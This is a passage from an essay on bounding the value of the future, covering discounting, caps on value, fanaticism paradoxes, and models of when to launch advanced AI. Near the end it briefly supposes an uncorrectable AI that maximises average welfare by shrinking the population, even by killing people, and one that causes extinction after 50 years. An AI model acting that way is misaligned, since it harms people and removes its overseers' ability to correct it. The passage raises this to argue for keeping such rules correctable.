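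But Ord doesn't need a finished theory to show that infinite totals are a poor reason to discount. His method agrees with the ordinary sum in every finite case and has problems only in some infinite ones. Discounting changes the comparison between almost any two finite futures whose benefits come at different times. Ord thinks it would be rash to revise how we value finite futures just because those values might fail for infinite ones.

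Nakamura (2025), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, keeps continuity and completeness and weakens Pareto instead. The weaker principle requires a stream to be better only if every generation gains by at least some fixed amount. The other axioms include finite anonymity, conditions that link finite horizons to the infinite one, and a weak form of additivity. Additivity here means that adding the same benefits to two streams doesn't change their order. It is enough to assume this when the benefits go to a single generation, or when all the streams repeat in a fixed cycle. The only ranking that satisfies such a set of axioms is the one by long-run average welfare, wherever that average exists:

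lim (T→∞) (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T)/T.

As the discount rate approaches zero, the discounted sum also approaches the long-run average, if we multiply it by 1 − β so that the weights always add up to 1. The average treats all generations alike and doesn't require choosing a rate. But (0, 1, 1, 1, …) and (1, 1, 1, …) have the same average, so a benefit to any finite number of generations counts for nothing. A billion years of misery followed by endless happiness counts as exactly as good as endless happiness from the start. If we write zeros after the end of a civilisation, every civilisation that eventually ends has the same value as extinction today.

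Some streams have no long-run average. For example, if the first generation has welfare 1, the next two have 0, the next four have 1, the next eight have 0, and so on, the running average keeps swinging between about one-third and two-thirds. Nakamura extends the ranking to such streams, but the axioms give only upper and lower bounds on the value of each.

If none of these repairs is good enough, Tarsney and Wilkinson see four ways to escape the problem:

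- discount later welfare;
- make value relative to each agent, or deny that the value of outcomes should guide our choices;
- count only those who will exist whatever we choose;
- ignore very small probabilities.

They think each has worse drawbacks than the impartial extensions. Averaging over people is not on the list, because it has much the same problem as summing. If there are infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones, we can get almost any average by choosing the order in which to count them.

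### The trilemma about tiny probabilities

Avoiding fanaticism is a more direct reason for a ceiling. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are about to die but have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of winning by a tenth of a percent. After 50,000 swaps, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of living 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, so you will almost certainly die without even the one year you started with.

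There are three ways to respond, and any theory that ranks prospects has to allow at least one of them.

- *Recklessness*: accept every swap, which amounts to fanaticism.
- *Timidity*: refuse some swap however large the new prize is, as any theory with a ceiling eventually does.
- *Non-transitivity*: each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

Suppose you maximise expected value, and n years of life are worth n/(n + 1,000). You would accept six swaps, which leave you with a 99.4% chance of a million years. You would refuse the seventh, whatever finite number of years the devil offered at the slightly lower probability.

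Although stopping there seems sensible, Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity has stranger results in other cases. Suppose a mechanism has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and that, on some timid theory, no number of lives saved could make up for a fall in this chance to 9.9%. The mechanism is then changed in stages. After the first stage, it saves 10,000 lives with probability 9.9% and 999 with probability 0.1%. After the second, it saves 100,000 or 998, with the same probabilities. Each stage multiplies the likelier benefit by ten and saves one fewer life in an outcome that is 99 times less likely. After a thousand stages, the mechanism saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives with probability 9.9% and otherwise nobody. On the timid theory this is no better than the original, so if "better than" is transitive, at least one of the stages was not an improvement.

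Distant lives can have equally extreme effects. Suppose a remote galaxy has some chance of containing n happy lives, whatever we do. One project here would create a trillion times n lives, but only if that galaxy is inhabited. Another would create n lives, but only in a situation that is a trillion times less likely and in which the galaxy is empty. For some n, a timid theorist has to deny that the first project is better, because the galaxy's inhabitants would already have brought value so close to its ceiling that further lives could add almost nothing. A cap on the difference humanity makes avoids this result, but it can conflict with stochastic dominance.

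Beckstead and Thomas object to recklessness too, arguing that it conflicts with plausible dominance principles once gambles have infinitely many possible outcomes. It also makes any chance of an infinite prize, however small, better than every finite certainty. Someone who merely suspects that a reckless theory is true will still be reckless if they handle moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility. So someone 99% confident in a ceiling may remain fanatical, unless they compare theories in a way that limits the unbounded theory's influence.

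Changing the theory of choice instead of the theory of value doesn't obviously help. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's account of risk aversion, a prize of utility u with probability p is worth r(p)u, where r(p) can be smaller than p. As long as r(p) is above zero, for any guaranteed prize there is a u large enough to make the gamble better.

Another option is to ignore outcomes below some threshold of probability. But ten more years of life could go in countless slightly different ways, each less likely than the threshold, so we would have to ignore all of them. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring the best and worst tails of a gamble except to break ties, but we would still have to choose where the tails begin. Linear theorists who avoid fanaticism this way therefore also need an arbitrary parameter.

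*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post on the paradox, recommends setting formal decision theory aside when values are huge, on the grounds that it is a tool whose rules we can sometimes violate without being irrational. Someone could then refuse the devil's later tickets without putting a ceiling on value. But if gambles define the comparison, there would also be no clear sense in which a settled universe is or isn't 10²² times as good as a common-sense utopia.

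Ord's best guess is that the solution lies in limits on what morality can demand. The gamble might be better, and choosing it might be praiseworthy, but declining it is still permissible. On this view, value has no ceiling, and fanaticism remains true as a claim about which option is better.

### The gambles each limit leaves open

A future can be better because it lasts longer, fills more space, contains more people at once or contains better lives. Most of the proposed limits restrict only some of these factors, so a fanatic can still gamble on the others. The examples below follow from each view's definition.

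Discounting reduces the weight of later value but doesn't limit how many people could exist in the near future. Even with discounting, a one-in-a-trillion chance that two trillion common-sense utopias will begin tomorrow has a higher expected value than the certainty that one will. Physics seems to rule out such an outcome, but fanaticism requires only a tiny probability that our physics is wrong. To avoid favoring such gambles, a discounter needs a separate limit on how much value each date can contribute.

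Even if we count only what we can affect, we can still bet on that being far more than we expect. If the expansion of space stopped accelerating, our descendants might reach any number of galaxies, so even a one-in-10³⁰ chance of this could outweigh everything we now expect to be within reach. If we instead cap the value of each region and add the results, we can make a similar bet on the number of regions.

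Averaging limits the value of adding more lives, but it can still favor a gamble on a single life with immense welfare. Suppose that 10²⁰ beings exist whatever we do, with average welfare zero. The common-sense utopia would add 10¹⁸ lives with welfare 1 and raise the average by 0.0099. A one-in-a-trillion chance of adding one life with welfare 10³⁰ would raise the expected average by 0.01, so the gamble is slightly better on this view.

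A defender of averaging can exclude this gamble by capping the welfare of each life. The devil's tickets are a direct test of that cap because they offer more years to one person. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that the value of extra happy years has a limit, though they cite Bernard Williams as the classic source for the view that it does. Averaging and the cap together put a ceiling on value, but neither does alone. A total utilitarian who accepts the cap can still gamble on the number of lives.

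The Saturation View limits the value of copies by giving each kind of experience a maximum value. But if there were infinitely many kinds with equal maxima, a world with enough of them could still be as good as we like. Forethought's draft therefore assumes that the maxima add up to a finite amount. Without that assumption, the value of variety could give us a reason to value the thousandth copy of an experience less than the first, but we could still gamble on a vast number of new kinds of experience.

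### The four tests applied

A single cap removes every gamble of this kind only if it applies to the value of the whole universe or to the whole difference that humanity makes. Even then, the badness of outcomes needs a limit too, or a tiny chance of enormous suffering could outweigh everything else. The table summarizes these results and the difficulties of each view.

| Proposal | 1. A reason of its own? | 2. Does the reason fix the parameter? | 3. Does it remove the problem? | 4. Does it spare ordinary choices? |
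|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting at a constant rate | Weak: kinship and closeness support weights that level off | No: any rate above zero makes an endless constant flow finite | In part: infinite space and vast present populations remain | Only at tiny rates; at 1% a year, one death now outweighs two in a century |
| Counting only what we can affect | Yes: the rest is the same whatever we do | Yes, given a place and date to start from | Infinite totals, if the region is finite; not fanaticism | Yes |
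| One cap on the whole universe | Little, apart from avoiding fanaticism | No | Fanaticism, yes; but an infinite universe may already be at the ceiling | Only if the cap is very high; otherwise distant lives can change our choices |
| Cap on the difference humanity makes | A wish to make a difference, which is about us more than the world | No | Yes, if good and bad both have limits | Only if the cap is very high; otherwise it can favour worse prospects for the world |
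| Cap on each region, then add | Little: isolation is a reason to add regions, not to cap them | No: the cap and the boundary are both open | No: gambles on more regions remain | Only if the caps are very high; otherwise the same life counts for less in a crowded region |
| Average welfare per being | Yes: Harsanyi's choice between societies, if you are sure to exist in each | For the average, yes; for the cap on each life, no | Fanaticism, only with that cap; infinite populations, no | No: it can favour adding miserable people over happy ones |
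| Long-run average over time | Yes: equal treatment of generations | Yes, where the average exists | It ranks many endless streams but not all; fanaticism remains if a generation's welfare has no limit | No: benefits that end count for nothing |
| Saturation View | Yes: the value of variety | No: the reach of each experience and the height of the ceiling are open | Fanaticism, if suffering has a limit too; infinite worlds, in part | Mostly, if the curve is almost straight at first |

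Counting only what we can affect does best on these tests, but it is the only proposal in the table that is not meant to cap value. The others have the most trouble with the second test, because neither infinite totals nor fanaticism gives us a reason to choose one height for the ceiling over another. In the formula n/(n + K), setting K at 10³⁰ rules out fanaticism in principle, but the 0.001% gamble still ranks above the common-sense utopia. The main reason to set K at ¼ instead is that the utopia then ranks higher.

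### Choosing a theory for its results

A defender of a ceiling can reply that choosing a theory for its results is how ethics normally works. Philosophers adjust general principles and judgements about cases until the two fit, a method that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Linear theorists do the same when they reject averaging because the happiness of ancient Egyptians seems irrelevant to our choices. We may reasonably give up separability if we are less confident in it than in the judgement that a sure utopia is better than a 0.001% gamble.

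MacAskill admits in Forethought's draft that some of the Saturation View's structure can be seen as chosen for the results it gives, such as escaping the Repugnant Conclusion. One example is the assumption that barely positive experiences can light only a limited part of the landscape of possible experiences. His first defence of this assumption is that similarity and distance in that landscape are tools for expressing which kinds of variety are worth having, rather than facts we discover. On this account, we use our judgement that the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant to decide how to draw the landscape.

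This is a legitimate way to build a theory, but if we draw the landscape to block the Repugnant Conclusion, we can't then count the fact that the theory blocks it as further evidence for the theory. Results that we didn't design the theory to produce would be better evidence, as would reasons that don't depend on the results. MacAskill's argument that creative insight has no barely positive form is one such reason.

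MacAskill also claims independent support for the ceiling, since only so much of the landscape of possible experiences can be filled. On his view, the devil's swaps stop being worthwhile once a tenfold increase in welfare could come only from near-copies of experiences that already exist in abundance. Someone who simply sets K at ¼ can say where they would stop swapping, but can't explain why the next solar system is worth so little. MacAskill's explanation is still incomplete, because it depends on the landscape being finite. He says one could either argue for this independently or defend it by its attractive results.

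The view also handles infinite worlds better than most. On the version that uses hyperreal numbers, every world has an ordinary finite score, and the choice of ultrafilter affects only ties between worlds with equal scores. MacAskill points out that he didn't have to add anything special to the view to get this result. But if an infinite universe already contains every kind of experience in abundance, every choice we face is between worlds that tie.

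The support a fitted theory gets from its results also depends on how far we can trust the judgements behind them. MacAskill suggests that our intuitions about worlds in which adding more suffering hardly matters may be unreliable, because the cases involve astronomical numbers of near-copies. The same doubt applies to the comparison between one happy solar system and 10²² of them. His thought experiment about a very long life, in which few of us would choose to repeat one perfect moment for ever, relies less on our grasp of such numbers. But it supports only a limit on the value of copies, which is a weaker conclusion than a limit on the value of the future.

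## What each limit implies for choices about advanced AI

Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year would allow extra safety work that lowers the chance of a permanent catastrophe. The delay is worthwhile if the chance falls far enough, but the fall required differs by a factor of more than 10²⁷ across the views discussed so far. Discounting requires a much larger fall than a linear theory does, while under a low cap or an average over few beings, almost any fall is enough.

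### Astronomical waste

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) opens with an apparent argument for haste. Energy from stars is going to waste when it could be supporting good lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each star supported ten billion biological people, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at once, so every second of delay would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers built around the stars ran simulated people instead, the loss would be about 10³⁸ lives per century of delay.

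Bostrom nevertheless concluded that a utilitarian should care about safety far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay we could cause would last years or decades. He calculated that lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years. This means that a year of delay reduces the future's value by less than a billionth. Ord's count of the galaxies that move out of reach each year gives a similar figure, one part in five billion.

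Bostrom thought this conclusion would survive "some degree of time-discounting", but he didn't say how much. He thought it would also survive if value partly levelled off, for instance because diversity grows more slowly than population, as long as a significant part of the value still added up.

### The price of a year

Let p be the chance of avoiding catastrophe if we launch advanced AI now, Δ the amount by which a year's delay raises that chance, and L the share of the future's value that the delay loses. The delay breaks even when

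(p + Δ)(1 − L) = p, so Δ is approximately pL.

The table below is a calculation from these assumptions, not a published result:

- The chance of success without the delay is 90%, and a catastrophe has the same value as extinction.
- Success leads to 10²² solar systems as good as the common-sense utopia, with 10¹⁸ lives in each.
- The delay moves this whole future back by a year and puts one part in five billion of it out of reach.
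- The extra year brings no other risk of extinction, and its own value is small enough to ignore.
- The low cap is x/(x + ¼), applied to good minus bad. For averaging, everyone in the future has welfare 1 and the background average is zero.

| View | Risk reduction that justifies a year's delay | Longest delay worth accepting to cut the risk by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, no discounting | one in 5.6 billion | 55 million years |
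| Discounting at 0.1% a year | 0.09 percentage points | 11 years |
| Discounting at 1% a year | 0.9 percentage points | 1.1 years |
| Low cap on the difference humanity makes | less than one in 10³⁰ | until only about 23 solar systems are left |
| Averaging, background of 10¹¹ beings | less than one in 10³⁰ | until there is room for only nine trillion more lives |
| Averaging, background of 10⁴² beings | one in 5.6 billion | 55 million years |

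Even a discount rate of 0.1% makes delay about five million times as bad as on the linear view. At 1%, a year's work would have to cut the risk from 10% to 9.1% to justify the delay. With a low cap, losing a few galaxies hardly matters because the remaining ones bring value almost to the cap. Losing them also hardly matters under averaging if the background population is small. If that population is large, averaging gives nearly the linear answer, unless the other beings are so happy that our extinction would count as an improvement.

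This result depends heavily on the assumption that waiting carries no other risk. Suppose each year brings a 0.1% chance of extinction from war, pandemics or other causes, which is the rate Stern used, and that a successful AI would end this risk. Waiting a year then lowers the chance of survival by another 0.09 percentage points, about five million times the linear threshold. For a linear theorist, whether to delay depends almost entirely on whether the year makes survival more likely overall.

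### When to stop waiting

We could also decide each year whether to wait again. Suppose the risk r from launching AI starts at 10% and falls continuously at a rate of 20% a year. If waiting loses value at rate L, the best launch date T maximises

(1 − r)e^(−LT).

Waiting is better as long as the chance of success grows proportionally faster than L, so we should launch when r has fallen to L/(L + 0.2).

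| View | Risk at launch, if waiting is otherwise safe | Wait | Risk at launch, with a 0.1% yearly risk from other causes | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | one in a billion | 92 years | 0.5% | 15 years |
| Low cap, or averaging with a small background | less than one in 10²⁹ | over 300 years | 0.5% | 15 years |
| Discounting at 0.1% | 0.5% | 15 years | 1.0% | 12 years |
| Discounting at 1% | 4.8% | 4 years | 5.2% | 3 years |

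If waiting also carries an ordinary risk, the linear, capped and averaging views all imply the same launch date for advanced AI, even though they assign vastly different values to the last galaxy. Only discounting still changes that date.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes a 2021 model by Binder with a similar stopping rule, in which the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the risk from other causes. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, a forum post on the same trade-off, found that a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity to accept, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

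### If only people alive today count

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom considers when to develop advanced AI from the standpoint of existing people and leaves the value of future generations for later work. He noted in 2003 that this standpoint gives more weight to speed, because existing people benefit only if advanced technology arrives before they die.

The simplest model in the 2026 paper compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, but with it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the risk that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x is below 97%.

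If waiting makes the launch safer, the best delay in most of Bostrom's cases is at most a few years. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the risk soon becomes low, and so does very slow progress, because waiting gains little. He often recommends reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, since researchers can learn most from studying the actual system.

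On Bostrom's figures, with a 90% chance of success, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by about 2.2 percentage points. But his model gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, whereas only about 0.8% of people do. With the actual rate, the threshold falls to about 0.65 points. The model exaggerates the harm of short delays because deaths are concentrated among the old.

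Discounting can move the launch date earlier or later. At a discount rate of 3%, and with Bostrom's original death rate, the threshold falls from 2.2 to 1.9 points if AI makes life longer but each year no better. The extra centuries count for little, so there is less reason to hurry. If each year after AI is twice as good, the threshold rises from 2.2 to 3.5 points, because waiting postpones the improvement. Bostrom reports the same reversal in his own models.

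A ceiling on the value of a life makes the gamble less attractive. If 40 more years of life provided half the maximum value that extra years could add, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 49%, assuming both life expectancies are fixed lengths. Bostrom tests only a milder case, in which each extra year adds less value but the total has no ceiling, and this lengthens some of the delays.

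In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the accelerationism of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent in present circumstances. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would quote it in support of acceleration while ignoring the many moral and practical problems it sets aside. A defender conceded that the paper's standpoint may not be correct and suggested treating it as one part of a more complex view. That matters for the 97% figure, which concerns when a gamble raises average life expectancy, not whether anyone may impose it on people who would refuse.

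### Fast minds and the choice of clock

Discounting favours early output as well as early launch. Suppose a civilisation has enough fuel to run a society for a billion years at an ordinary pace, or for a million years at a thousand times that pace. Without discounting, both plans give a billion years' worth of experience. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, the slow plan is worth 1,000 years of experience at the ordinary pace, and the fast plan is worth a million.

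Digital minds might make such speeds possible, since a program can run faster on better hardware. But a discounter then has to say which clock measures the delay. Let s be the number of years that a mind experiences in each calendar year, and F the value of one experienced year. If the mind runs for ever, its total value is

- sF/δ, if we discount by calendar time
- F/δ, if we discount by experienced time.

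If a society runs a thousand times faster than ours and δ is 1%, discounting by calendar time makes its first calendar year alone worth about 995F, about ten times as much as the endless future of a society at human speed. Discounting by experienced time makes the fast society's entire future worth only 100F, and all but one part in 22,000 of that comes in the first calendar year. Goetz's example of a civilisation that lives and discounts a hundred times faster also used experienced time.

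How a civilisation should use its computers also depends on whether it discounts by calendar time or experienced time. Suppose running one mind a thousand times faster takes as much hardware as running a thousand minds at ordinary speed. The two options are equally valuable under calendar discounting, but the thousand slower minds are a thousand times as valuable under experienced-time discounting.

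Before any fast minds exist, a year's delay lowers the future's value by 1% whether we discount by calendar time or experienced time, so the earlier calculation stands. Once they exist, the two methods give different results. If a ship takes 40 years to reach another star, a society running at a thousand times our speed experiences 40,000 years during the voyage, so discounting by experienced time gives the arrival a weight of e^(−400). But if everyone paused their minds during the voyage, no experienced time would pass and the arrival would keep its full weight.

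Discounting by experienced time also requires a rule for people who don't yet exist. If discounting starts at each person's birth, every new life begins with full weight, and discounting puts no ceiling on the number of lives worth adding. If it also counts the time their ancestors experienced, two babies born on the same day could have very different weights because one comes from a society whose minds run faster. Discounting by calendar time avoids this problem, but it makes the value of the future depend heavily on how fast we can run minds in the next few centuries.

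### Economic models of AI risk

Economists have modeled how much extinction risk is worth accepting in exchange for faster growth. Their models usually put a ceiling on the utility a person can get from a year's consumption, rather than on the value of the world.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that using AI for another year raises consumption by a proportion g but brings a probability h of extinction. Let u(c) be the yearly utility of consumption c, and u′(c) the utility of a little more. It is best to keep using AI until

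u(c) / (u′(c)c) = g/h.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States it is now about six, since people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume around $40,000 a year. If AI adds 10% to consumption each year with a 1% risk, the right side is ten, so people should continue with AI until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

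With logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling, people should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. The other versions use the coefficient of relative risk aversion, a standard measure of how quickly extra consumption loses value. Utility has a ceiling when this coefficient is above one. When it is two, people should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should stop at once in all these versions, because the right side of the stopping condition is then only five.

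The discount rate makes no difference in this model. Jones assumes that growth and extinction both happen immediately and that consumption then stays constant, so discounting scales the gains and losses by the same factor.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) assume that consumption grows by 1.75% a year without AI and might grow by 30% a year with it. The table shows the highest risk of immediate extinction they would accept at a discount rate of 3%, beside the total risk in Jones's model. The two columns measure slightly different things, since Jones calculates when to stop and Growiec and Prettner calculate when to refuse AI altogether.

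| Utility from consumption | Jones | Growiec and Prettner |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, no ceiling | 33% | 45% |
| Ceiling, coefficient 1.5 | not given | 0.28% |
| Ceiling, coefficient 2 | 4% | 0.001% |
| Ceiling, coefficient 3 | 2% | not given |

(The text of the paper prints the middle figure as 0.0028%, but its table and formulas give 0.28%.)

Most of the gap between the two models in the third row depends on how close people already are to the ceiling. In Jones's version, current utility is six-sevenths of the maximum, so even infinite consumption starting tomorrow would justify a risk of at most 14%. The other paper's results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the level at which life has zero utility. With a coefficient of two, people could then gain only another 1/47,000 of the maximum utility. The caution therefore comes more from placing the ceiling just above present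 living standards than from having a ceiling at all.

In the second model, the effect of the discount rate depends on whether utility has a ceiling. With logarithmic utility, which has none, lowering the rate from 5% to 0.2% raises the acceptable risk from 34% to 88%, because patient people care more about enormous consumption later. Growiec and Prettner describe this as a general pattern, but with a coefficient of 1.5, the same change lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway, so a patient planner gains little by getting there sooner.

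Discounting has a larger effect if AI brings growth first and certain extinction later. With logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 5%, the planner would accept extinction 30 years after launch in return for 30% growth. At 0.2%, extinction would have to be at least 267 years away. Without discounting, the planner would refuse however distant the extinction, because accepting would mean giving up an endless future of infinite value for one of finite value.

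Even the logarithmic version supports heavy spending on safety. Growiec and Prettner consider a 1% risk of immediate extinction together with a 1% risk that an initially well-behaved AI cannot be corrected and causes extinction after 50 years. With 30% growth and a discount rate of 3%, people would give up a quarter of their consumption every year to remove both risks.

Two further changes could make a planner with bounded utility much less cautious. Jones finds that large risks become acceptable if AI also cures diseases, because extra years of life don't lose value as quickly as extra consumption. He also doesn't model the possibility that AI increases the number of people. If AI allowed us to settle 10²² solar systems, a planner who added up everyone's welfare could accept almost any risk short of certainty, even if each person's yearly utility had a strict ceiling.

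### Fixing the rule too early

These choices may become permanent if people build a rule of value into an AI that later runs much of the economy and nobody can correct. Growiec and Prettner note that an AI maximising total welfare might bring about the Repugnant Conclusion. An AI maximising average welfare at each date might aim for a small population, which it could reach by means ranging from birth control to killing people.

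Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a society which discounts wrongly could lose most of the attainable value. Most of that loss would not come from launching AI at the wrong time. In the earlier example with a 0.1% yearly risk from other causes, a society that discounts at 1% when the linear view is correct would launch AI about 12 years too early and lose about 4% of the expected value.

The larger loss would come from forgoing projects whose benefits lie very far in the future. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, the society could still spread across its own galaxy. But the benefits of a million-year voyage to another group of galaxies would be multiplied by e^(−1,000), so no generation would fund one before the expansion of space made such voyages impossible. On a linear theory, a society that kept only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, out of some 20 billion it could have reached, would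 get about three billionths of the attainable value.

A society that wrongly treats value as linear could lose as much in other ways. If a 1% discount rate were correct, it would lose only about 8% by launching AI on the linear schedule. But if value has a low cap, it could lose nearly everything by giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for the 0.001% gamble. Even without gambling, it would be content with a settled universe in which 1% of the stars were bad, which is worth almost nothing if good and bad have separate low caps. And if the Saturation View is right, filling every galaxy with copies of one happy life would miss most of the attainable value.

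Some of these mistakes can be corrected later. A linear society that has survived and settled many galaxies can remove suffering or replace copies with more varied lives, if it can still change its rule. But a discounting society can't get back galaxies that have moved out of reach, and no society can recover from a gamble that ends in extinction.

People who are unsure which rule is correct have a reason to postpone committing to one, but the rules differ on how much value the delay would lose. Delaying the whole future by a century to deliberate would lose almost none of its value on the linear view, but 63% of it at a discount rate of 1% a year. The loss would be much smaller if the society could use the time to settle nearby stars and improve people's lives, while putting off only the decisions that later generations couldn't reverse.
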